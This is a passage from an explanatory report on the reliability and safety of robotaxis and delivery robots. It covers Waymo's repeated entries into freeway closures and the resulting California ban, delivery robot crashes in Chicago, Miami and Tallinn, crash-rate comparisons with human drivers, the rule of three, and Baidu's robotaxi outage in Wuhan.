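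The June software addressed both causes. According to the filing, it improved recognition of roadworks, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed cars when they might be inside a closure. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help cars that had entered a closure. The company began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, though Popa dates the return of freeway rides to late July.

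This was a serious attempt at a repair, but cars began entering closures again within months. The 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall notice, which Wilkins quotes. That sounds more like keeping cars away from closures than teaching them to recognize one, and it would help little with a closure the company did not know about. Three more cars drove into closures three days after the update.

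The DMV cited a different group of three, which entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. These cars are presumably among the eight in the recall filing. If so, 18 of the 24 entries in the table happened on just four days. Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is a poor description of seven cars making the same mistake on the same day, because cars with identical software are likely to misread the same row of cones in the same way.

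When one car in a fleet drives into roadworks, the controller can immediately close that stretch of road to all the others, whereas other drivers learn nothing from a human driver's mistake. The clusters suggest that Waymo's controls were not doing this quickly enough, unless the cars entered almost together. Blocking the road this way would also be a useful protection until the cars can recognize every closure on their own.

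#### The ban and the recall

California's order applied to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV found that the company's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". In response, Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, where California has no authority (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026). It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The cars still run on surface streets.

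The main difference from the spring is who can end the restriction. In April and May, Waymo's own safety committee limited freeway driving, and the company later lifted the limits. This time Waymo must satisfy the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman stressed in a statement quoted by Popa that the cars had kept entering work zones "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions". Waymo had judged two repairs good enough and both failed, so it was reasonable to take the decision away from the company.

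Waymo points out that none of the autumn closures led to a collision or injury, but 11 entries are too few to show that the risk is low. By the formula applied earlier to QT-1 and its storm, 11 independent entries without a collision are compatible with a risk of up to 24% per entry. The true risk is probably far lower, but even a small risk is hard to accept where people are working on foot beside fast traffic.

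The DMV has given no timetable, and it will have trouble deciding how much evidence is enough. There were eight entries in the 37 days to 6 November, or about one every four and a half days. If the update had done nothing, Waymo would still have had about a 52% chance of going the next three days without an entry, assuming entries were independent. It would have needed about two weeks without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Because entries come in clusters, it would actually have needed longer.

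Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. If those cars cover a fortieth of the distance the driverless fleet did, they will need 80 weeks to collect the evidence that fleet collected in two. Waymo will therefore have to create closures, with cones on a test track or in simulation, and show that the software handles arrangements its engineers did not design it for.

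The recall filed on 19 November covers cars with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, which appears to be the whole fleet. Waymo owns all the cars and can update their software itself, so nobody has to take one back to a garage. But it had no final remedy when Rivers wrote on 30 November, so it was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, also for 4,488 vehicles. A car had been following an officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had already finished the update for this recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A company can therefore file a recall after it has made the repair or before it has developed one.

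### The November floods

While the freeway ban was in the news, Waymo also had to pause its Bay Area service. Heavy rain flooded San Francisco on 18 November, and the pause began at about 11 a.m. and was still in effect at 3 p.m. One car was blocking traffic at the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. These details come from The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents that relies on press reports.

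Waymo already knew that floods were a weak point. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened the weather limits and updated the maps for all of them by 20 April as an interim measure.

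Floods also make it harder to stop safely. A car should stop before it reaches the water, because if it stops in the water it may stall, trap its passengers or block the road for everyone else. The onboard software therefore has to detect the flood early enough for the car to stop in time.

The pause compares well with Waymo's response to the blackout in December 2025, when service continued for hours after the traffic lights failed. Waymo says it tracked the storm and reduced the fleet in advance, so fewer cars were out when the streets flooded. At least two cars still got stuck. A company can do this before a storm because forecasters usually give some warning, but substation fires happen without warning.

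When a robotaxi fleet pauses for heavy rain, passengers lose their rides in the worst weather. This is tolerable while people have other ways to travel. If robotaxis replaced most taxis and a good share of private cars, a citywide pause would be much harder to accept.

### Who can order a fleet out of an area

Fleet operators make most corrections themselves, but they lose money on lost trips, so they may wait too long to act. Several public bodies in the United States can also intervene.

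California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, took effect for driverless fleets in July 2026. It lets emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary around an area such as a fire or a crash. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The cars must also have a two-way voice link so that an officer standing beside one can talk to a remote worker. Under the DMV's 2026 rules, companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Waymo took far longer than that during the San Francisco blackout.

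These powers are useful for keeping moving cars away from firefighters. In two minutes, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour can cover about 0.8 miles, enough to clear most emergency scenes. But an order to leave cannot move a car that is waiting for an agent, stuck behind another robotaxi or standing in water. In a large emergency, these may be the cars that officials most want to move. The voice link also works only if the car has stopped near the officer, so it would not have helped the patrol on Interstate 280.

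The DMV approves where a company may run driverless cars and under what conditions, and it can restrict or suspend that permission. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asked a second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, to approve its updated passenger safety plan. Waymo cited a larger service area that the DMV had approved on 21 November 2025. A company therefore needs permission from both agencies to carry passengers, and either agency can withdraw it.

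The freeway order took effect five days after the Interstate 280 incident, which shows how fast a state regulator can move. But the public learned of it only on 17 November, from the *San Francisco Business Times*. If the hazard was imminent, the road crews exposed to it had a strong claim to hear about the order the day it took effect.

NHTSA, the federal regulator, oversees recalls nationwide, so it has more reach than California, though a recall does not necessarily take a car off the road. NHTSA can also be slow. It opened its inquiry into whether the school-bus fix had worked almost a year after the recall.

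Local authorities have the least power, even though their buses and fire engines share the streets with driverless cars. Austin's schools and San Francisco's supervisors could ask Waymo for changes or answers, but they could not order its cars off the streets.

This patchwork is untidy, but it avoids Sledge's mistake because no company can make itself the only one with permission to stop its machines. Getting information to the official who can use it is harder, since the first people to see a problem are often bus drivers or road crews.

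### How quickly to update a whole fleet

When engineers find a dangerous fault, they have reason to send a fix to every car at once, because it can correct one car's mistake across the whole fleet, which isn't possible with 4,000 human drivers. But a bad update reaches every car just as easily. After the August 2025 release that caused Waymo's school-bus fault, 89 days passed before every car had the correction.

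Companies can limit this risk with a staged release, in which a small part of the fleet gets the update first. The rest of the fleet then keeps the old fault for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that 4,000 cars have a fault that sends each of them into a closed lane once every 1,000 days on average. A new update would cure it completely, unless it contains a hidden mistake, in which case each car would enter a closed lane once every 200 days. It takes engineers a week to recognize a bad update and go back to the old version. The expected number of entries in that week depends on how they release it:

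| How the company releases the update | If the update is good | If it contains the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| To all 4,000 cars at once | 0 | 140 |
| To 400 cars first | 25 | 39 |
| To 400 cars first, with the others kept off freeways | 0 | 14 |

If the company is choosing between the first two rows, it should release the update to every car at once when the chance of a hidden mistake is below 20%. Above that, a trial is safer. Engineers are often very confident in a repair they have just finished, but after Waymo's two unsuccessful attempts, 20% seems a reasonable guess for this problem.

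Keeping the other cars off freeways gives the best result in both columns. The fleet loses some trips, but nobody has to rush the update. This is the strongest argument for a restriction even when engineers think a fix is nearly ready. Waymo restricted freeway driving before its June release. In the autumn, its cars were still on freeways when it sent the 6 November update, and they entered closed lanes again three days later.

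A trial catches frequent mistakes much better than rare ones. Waymo's rate in the autumn was about one entry per 18,500 car-days, assuming a fleet of 4,000 cars. At that rate, 400 cars would have only a 14% chance of at least one entry in a week, so a week without one would be weak evidence that the fix had worked. A trial would probably have missed the school-bus fault too. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case 33 days after the August release, and by then the faulty software could have been anywhere in the fleet.

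To test rare situations, engineers can replay recordings of past incidents through the new software before any car receives it. This should catch the return of an old fault, such as driving between the cones on a stretch of Route 101. It will miss a new kind of mistake unless someone has included a situation that triggers it, which can be hard to foresee. In August 2025, a change to how the cars predicted what other road users would do also affected how the cars behaved around school buses, although it did not look like it would.

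## How single robots fail, and how often

Waymo's trouble with school buses and traffic cones spread across its fleet, but each incident began with one car making one mistake. Engineers judge a single machine by its reliability, which is how consistently it does its job, and its safety, which is how well it avoids causing harm. A delivery robot that freezes on a wide sidewalk is unreliable but safe, because the worst result is a late meal. The same fault is dangerous on a railway crossing. A robot that delivers every meal on time by running red lights is reliable but unsafe.

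The two goals can also conflict. A delivery robot that stops whenever its software is unsure will hit fewer people but complete fewer deliveries, and the safety benefit may shrink if stopped robots get in people's way.

### Stuck between two rules

In Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), Powell and Donovan are on Mercury, where failing equipment will soon leave them exposed to the Sun's heat. They need selenium to repair it, so Donovan sends the robot SPD-13, or "Speedy", to a pool 17 miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned. The men find it circling the pool and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

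In Asimov's explanation, the Second Law makes Speedy obey orders, but Donovan gave this one casually, so it has little force. The Third Law makes Speedy protect itself, and the manufacturer strengthened that law because the robot was expensive. Speedy approaches the pool until the danger from damaging gases there outweighs the order, and it retreats if it gets any closer. It therefore keeps circling at the distance where the two laws balance.

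An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to fix. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 400 divided by the square of his distance from the pool in metres. The two balance at 10 metres, because 400 ÷ 10² = 4. If the danger becomes four times as great, the circle's radius grows to 20 metres. If the order becomes four times as strong, the radius shrinks to 5 metres, which is still too far away for Speedy to collect the selenium. Donovan would have to make the order 100 times as strong to bring Speedy within a metre of the pool.

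Powell first tries to increase the danger with a chemical that releases more harmful gas, but Speedy settles into a new circle. Powell then walks out into the heat, where he will die unless Speedy rescues him. The First Law outweighs the other two, so Speedy comes to get him. The men then send Speedy to a different pool with a much firmer order.

Real robots can get stuck in a similar way. One long-established steering method treats the destination as a magnet that attracts the robot and each obstacle as a magnet that repels it. Where the forces cancel, the robot stops or wanders back and forth, even though every part works. Engineers can add a check that makes the robot try another route or request help if, for example, it has come no closer to its destination in two minutes. Speedy has no such check, so the men discover the problem only when it fails to return.

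Speedy never attacks anyone, but the men will die if it doesn't finish the job, so its unreliability is also a safety problem. This is rarely true of a robot carrying noodles, but it would be true of one carrying urgently needed medicine.

### How delivery robots fail

#### Missing a sheet of glass

On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter in Chicago. In videos described by Popular Science, the robot was almost halfway past the shelter when it suddenly veered into it. Nobody was hurt. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the robot has three sensors so that each can catch what the others miss, but all three failed at once. His explanation appears in *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article on the website of GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania.

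Three sensors are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Clean glass is a problem for any sensor that relies on light, so conditions that make one fail can make all three fail. This is a common-cause failure inside a single machine, similar to two remote agents making the same mistake because they work from the same poor image.

The weather may have been part of the cause. Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, pointed out that dirt and snow make shelter glass easier to detect in winter, while rain can wash it clean. His student Malakhi Hopkins is working on an ultrasonic sensor. One such sensor would probably help more than several extra cameras, because sound does not pass through glass as light does.

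Serve sent a crew to clear up the glass, then updated its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) reports that the company also updated its perception software and hardware. Slowing down was a sensible first fix, but it helps only where the shelter is already on the robot's map. A robot might still hit a shop's glass door in the same light.

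Two days after the Serve crash, a Coco Robotics robot smashed another Chicago bus shelter for a different reason. Coco told GRASP Lab that dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and that a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter to get around one of its posts. Coco accepted the repair costs, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026). It also retrained its operators and told them never to take a robot through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks. That rule addresses the actual mistake, because an operator who sees the street through the robot's cameras can't independently check for glass that the cameras miss.

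#### Breaking down on the tracks

Another Coco robot stalled on railway tracks in Miami on 15 January 2026, and a train destroyed it about 15 minutes later. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) records no injuries. Coco attributed the stall to a "rare hardware failure", but the entry does not identify the part that broke or any repair.

Remote staff can do little for a robot whose motor has died except send someone to carry it away or, if it is stuck on a railway crossing, phone the railway. American crossings display an emergency number for this purpose. Fifteen minutes should be long enough for the call, and a robot that reports its position could trigger the alarm automatically.

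The fault would have mattered much less almost anywhere else. At 5 miles per hour, a robot crosses 10 metres of track in less than five seconds. If a half-hour trip includes one such crossing, and breakdowns happen at random moments, only about one breakdown in 400 will happen on the tracks. A small company could therefore go years without a breakdown on the tracks and conclude that its breakdowns are harmless. It could reduce the risk, without improving the robot, by choosing routes that avoid railway crossings.

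#### Crossing on red

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot run by Starship Technologies entered a crossing against a red light in Tallinn, the capital of Estonia. A city bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), citing the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. The bus also hit the robot. The impact flung it across the road, according to the news agency dpa's account in BRF's *Estland*.

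Starship blamed the evening light, an illuminated advertisement and how the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Its operations chief, Pepe Aaviksoo, also said a light sensor had not worked properly, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026).

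Accounts differ on what the robot did after the collision. Loštšin (2026) reported for ERR, in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, that the robot left before the police arrived. The city's transport company said that leaving the scene may be an offence. Aaviksoo denies that the robot fled, and says it stayed for about ten minutes and then contacted support staff, who had it moved off the road. In The Machine Record's slightly different account, the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Either would be a reasonable way to clear a junction, but would leave injured passengers with no one to talk to. Daily Baltic reports that the police were to investigate why the robot drove away.

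For now, Starship has rerouted its robots around that junction. This prevents a repeat there, but other crossings presumably also have lit advertisements behind their traffic lights. A more general fix would require more evidence for green than for red, as with the school-bus question in Austin, because only wrongly reading a light as green can hurt people. The robot should also check separately for approaching vehicles, since a bus is much easier to detect than the colour of a small lamp.

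*Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Aaviksoo as saying, "There are many lessons to be learned, but exceptional situations do occur." Starship's site claims more than ten million deliveries, according to 凤凰网, so a failure that occurs once in a million deliveries would already have happened about ten times.

The crash also weakens the common argument that small robots can do little harm because they are slow and light. The robot was probably too light to do much damage to a bus, but the passengers fell because the driver tried to avoid hitting it.

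#### Hitting and blocking pedestrians

At Arizona State University, a Starship robot abruptly changed direction and ran into an employee, who fell and was injured. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* describes the case, which it found in a police report. A Starship employee asked the police for the woman's details to offer her the company's insurance information and some promo codes. Wilkins also mentions a lawsuit in Arizona by a 73-year-old woman who alleges that a Starship robot pushed her over and kept ramming her as she tried to get up. If that is accurate, the robot treated a person on the ground as an obstacle to push past, which is a worse fault than a bad turn. A robot this slow should stop and request help after hitting someone.

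A robot can also endanger a pedestrian by standing still, which would ordinarily count as safe. In 2019, the University of Pittsburgh paused a trial of Starship robots after Emily Ackerman, a student who uses a wheelchair, reported that one had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get out of a busy road. Robots can avoid this by waiting to one side of the ramp, but the company must first mark every ramp on its maps or develop software that recognizes them.

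### What the companies count

After the shelter crash, Coco said that its robots had completed more than a million miles of deliveries and that this was the first incident of its kind. These figures give a failure rate per mile, which most delivery companies don't offer, but a rate based on one event is very uncertain. By the standard calculation for rare events, one crash in a million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 4.7 per million miles, or one every 211,000 miles.

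The numerator is a bigger problem. Coco defined "this kind" of incident after it happened, and narrowly, as a collision with a structure like a shelter. That definition excludes the robot that a train had destroyed two months earlier, as well as a robot that drove into a flood, blocked a ramp or needed rescue by its operator.

Starship's site describes its robots as 99% autonomous, according to 凤凰网. The figure could refer to distance, time or trips. If 1% of trips need a person, that is 100,000 of the first ten million deliveries. If people control 1% of the distance, that is about 53 feet of a one-mile trip, roughly the width of a large road, so a robot could be 99% autonomous and still need a person for every dangerous crossing. The figure also doesn't measure how often the robots make mistakes. The Tallinn robot may have been fully autonomous when it crossed on red.

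GRASP Lab put the two companies' combined fleet in Chicago at about 100 robots. If that many had been working for six months before the crashes, they would have put in about 18,000 robot-days, or 9,000 for each of the two broken shelters. At that rate, a city with 9,000 such robots would lose about one shelter a day unless the repairs worked. These estimates are rough because they rest on two crashes and a guess about the fleet's earlier size.

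To judge reliability, a customer or a city would want to know the share of deliveries that arrive, how often a person has to step in, and how long a stuck robot waits for rescue. To judge safety, they would want to know the number of injuries, contacts with people, and unplanned stops in roads or on ramps. All of these need to be measured against miles travelled or deliveries made, preferably both, because a robot can cross many roads in a short distance.

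### Waymo compared with human drivers

Robotaxi safety is much better documented, because American companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death.

The improvement varies a great deal with the type of crash. These are some of the larger groups of injury crashes, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

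| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo's cars almost never crash by themselves and rarely collide at intersections. Nearly half of their injury crashes are front-to-rear, often because another driver hit the Waymo. The table counts crashes regardless of fault.

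Waymo wrote the comparison, but it is fairly open about its method. The comparison extends *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo calculates human crash rates from police-reported crashes and estimated miles driven in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because many human drivers do not report minor injuries, it also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police.

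#### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places and years. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles, and human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion. That works out at about 1.3 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.1 for humans.

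Sixty-four crashes is not a large number, but even with 80, Waymo's rate would have been about 60% lower. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own 82%, although the two figures cover different periods.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but that figure means almost nothing because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer would greatly change the result.

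Waymo's own page gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The IIHS figure measures a different outcome, and dense traffic may cause many collisions that damage a car without hurting anyone. But Waymo's human benchmark also varies most between cities on injury crashes, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The IIHS figure is a reason not to quote the 90% as if it applied to every kind of crash.

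#### What could be wrong with the comparison

Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of the IIHS study. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect using crashes from every American company that files reports with NHTSA. Just over half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes compared for severity, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human-driver crashes. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in injury rates.

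If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion as 28% to 44%, its advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82% to about 72%. Also removing Waymo's allowance for unreported human crashes would reduce it to about 59%. These figures are approximate because the crashes in Jang's data are older and come from several companies, but they suggest that the two objections reduce Waymo's advantage without eliminating it.

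Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarized in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. Older cars therefore explain little of the difference. Nobody has comparable data for sober, attentive drivers. The average is the right standard for deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries today, though a careful driver might reasonably want a higher one.

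Waymo also acknowledged in an earlier edition of its page that it could not adjust for time of day. Crash rates are usually higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages. If Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles late at night than human drivers do, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

The lack of freeway data is a larger gap. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes occur on interstates and freeways, where Waymo's cars were not yet driving without a human during the IIHS study. Waymo's own comparison also excludes freeways, so neither result covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes.

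When Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers, it counts only crashes in which something touched its car. This is reasonable because police data on human crashes leave out vehicles that were not hit. But if a Waymo car made a bus brake hard and the two did not collide, the comparison would omit any passengers who fell. It would also omit cases in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus or stalled in front of an ambulance. The crash rate is good evidence about safety in collisions, but it was not meant to measure the other ways a fleet can endanger people.

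#### Who hits whom

Jang's study measures only the share of crashes of each type, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang can therefore include companies that do not publish their miles, but the study cannot show whether their cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

Two differences between driverless and human-driven crashes held under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a smaller share, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. Both differences are consistent with Waymo's own comparison.

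In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Jang looked for signs that robotaxis provoke these crashes by braking abruptly, and found that driverless cars were, if anything, less likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when a rear-end crash happened. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a car can brake hard and still be moving on impact.

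The study also found a problem with the crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. Jang used a language model to classify them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore used the contact records for the rear-end result. The companies' wording could also mislead a human reader, and IIHS's researchers read their crash descriptions by hand. IIHS wants a standard national system for reporting crashes and mileage, which would reduce the need to interpret the companies' descriptions.

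### The rule of three

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are rare. If a fleet has driven *n* miles without killing anyone, the highest plausible death rate (the 95% upper limit) is about 3 ÷ *n* per mile.

The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no events by luck. If the true rate is *r* events per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is 2.996, or about 3. A higher rate would make a record with no events even less likely. The limit for QT-1 and its storms came from the exact version of the same rule.

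Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The national rate has since ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), and a higher rate would shorten the required distance somewhat.

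At 271.3 million miles, Waymo has nearly covered the distance, but its record is not clean. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count the crash. Each death raises the distance a fleet needs:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
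|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Even then, the comparison would be poor because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways. Crash rates vary so much by place that Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide useful evidence much sooner. Waymo reports no crashes with a serious injury or a death in three of its cities, which makes them a good test of the rule:

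| City | Waymo miles | Upper limit by the rule of three, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's page lists 100% reductions for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The evidence is strong in Los Angeles, where the upper limit on Waymo's rate is less than a third of the human rate, and marginal in Austin. In Atlanta, the upper limit is higher than the human rate, and average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same perfect record.

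The rule also assumes that the machine and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's total combines many software releases, and the August 2025 update showed that a new release can introduce a fault. Waymo's cars drove 50.7 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, a single release would need about 16 months without a death to reach 275 million miles, and engineers will have replaced it long before then. Waymo is also expanding to 15 American cities and more, and its cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Miles driven in Phoenix are weaker evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a city with snow.

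### Two hours with Dave

Powell tested Dave for two hours without finding a fault. The rule of three puts the upper limit on Dave's failure rate at 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 failures an hour, so the test was compatible with a breakdown every 40 minutes.

A longer test in the office would not have helped much. If Powell had kept Dave doing arithmetic for 300 hours, the upper limit on its failure rate would have dropped to one failure per 100 hours of arithmetic. But Dave broke down when it had to direct six robots through an emergency, and *n* was still zero for that situation. Since three divided by zero is undefined, the test would have put no upper limit on the failure rate in emergencies. The manufacturer's clean laboratory tests had the same weakness if, as the story suggests, they never required a six-way order under pressure.

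Coco's robots, likewise, could have passed clean glass in dull light only a few times in their million miles, and that count matters more for the bus shelter than the total distance. A company can make a test more informative by counting such encounters and deliberately creating more. Powell eventually does this by staging a cave-in, and learns more in a few minutes than in two hours at his desk.

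## When a whole fleet fails at once

A fleet operator cannot use the average breakdown rate to predict how many machines will break down on the same day, because that depends on what the machines share.

### One fault in a thousand robots

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, and each fails on one day in 1,000, so that about one robot fails per day on average. If the faults are independent, one repair van would be enough, because ten or more robots would fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. The chance of all 1,000 failing on a given day would be 1 in 10^3000.

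Suppose the fleet can also have a common-cause failure, because all 1,000 robots rely on the same security certificate and on one day in 10,000 a mistake with it stops every one of them. This adds 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 failures a day, so the average rises only from 1 to 1.1. But the whole fleet now stops about once in 27 years. If 30 companies ran fleets like this, one of them would lose its whole fleet this way about once a year.

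Engineers call the share of failures that have a common cause the beta factor. Here it is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. Making each robot ten times as reliable would cut the average from 1.1 failures a day to 0.2, but the whole fleet would stop as often as before. After such a stop, if the repair van's crew needed an hour to free each robot, it would have to work day and night for six weeks.

A good record offers little reassurance. If the risk of a fleet-wide stop were one in 10,000 each day, the company would still have an 83% chance of getting through its first five years without one. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 days without a stop, or 82 years, to show that the risk was below that level. Engineers cannot wait that long, so they have to look for the things their robots share that could stop them all at once.

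### The outage in Wuhan

Baidu, a Chinese internet company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go, which had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, cars began to stop on main roads and elevated expressways, according to a police report cited by TechNode. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected. That is about a tenth of the fleet. It is unclear whether the rest were parked, kept driving or went uncounted.

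One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. His 20-minute trip took almost two hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. Apollo Go offered him two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

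One other passenger used the emergency button to reach a staff member within seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Another pressed it several times, was cut off each time, and then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, 凤凰网 reported. The outage had stopped the cars and overwhelmed the support staff, much as the blackout did in San Francisco.

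The police said that nobody was injured and that passengers got out safely, according to Firstpost. But TechNode reported several rear-end collisions with the stopped cars, and Wang mentions videos of such crashes. Both accounts can be true, since many rear-end collisions hurt nobody. Passengers could also have been "trapped" even if the doors opened, as the police officer stated, because getting out into a fast lane is dangerous.

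The Next Web calls this kind of event a correlated failure. A power cut can stop every train on a line, so The Next Web goes too far when it argues that conventional transport has nothing like it. The Next Web also suggests that Waymo's remote safety drivers would have made such an outage less serious, but Waymo has no remote drivers, and its remote staff were the bottleneck in San Francisco.

#### Still no official cause

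The police attributed the outage to a "system failure", which describes the symptom more than the cause, and said they were still investigating. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised the findings would become public. By early September, Apollo Go had still not disclosed what went wrong, according to FintecDaily. In late November, Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) still referred only to many cars stopping abnormally.

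The most popular explanation, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central systems, is conjecture. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that this was more likely than a fault in the driving software. TechNode's analysts suggested that a communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop". In July, a commentary on 凤凰网 presented the loss of contact as established but cited no official finding.

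The recorded message in Lu's car and a customer service agent's remark to another passenger about a network fault both fit this explanation. They are weak evidence, because the agent may have been repeating the same message. Lu's car eventually drove off the carriageway, so it had not broken down completely.

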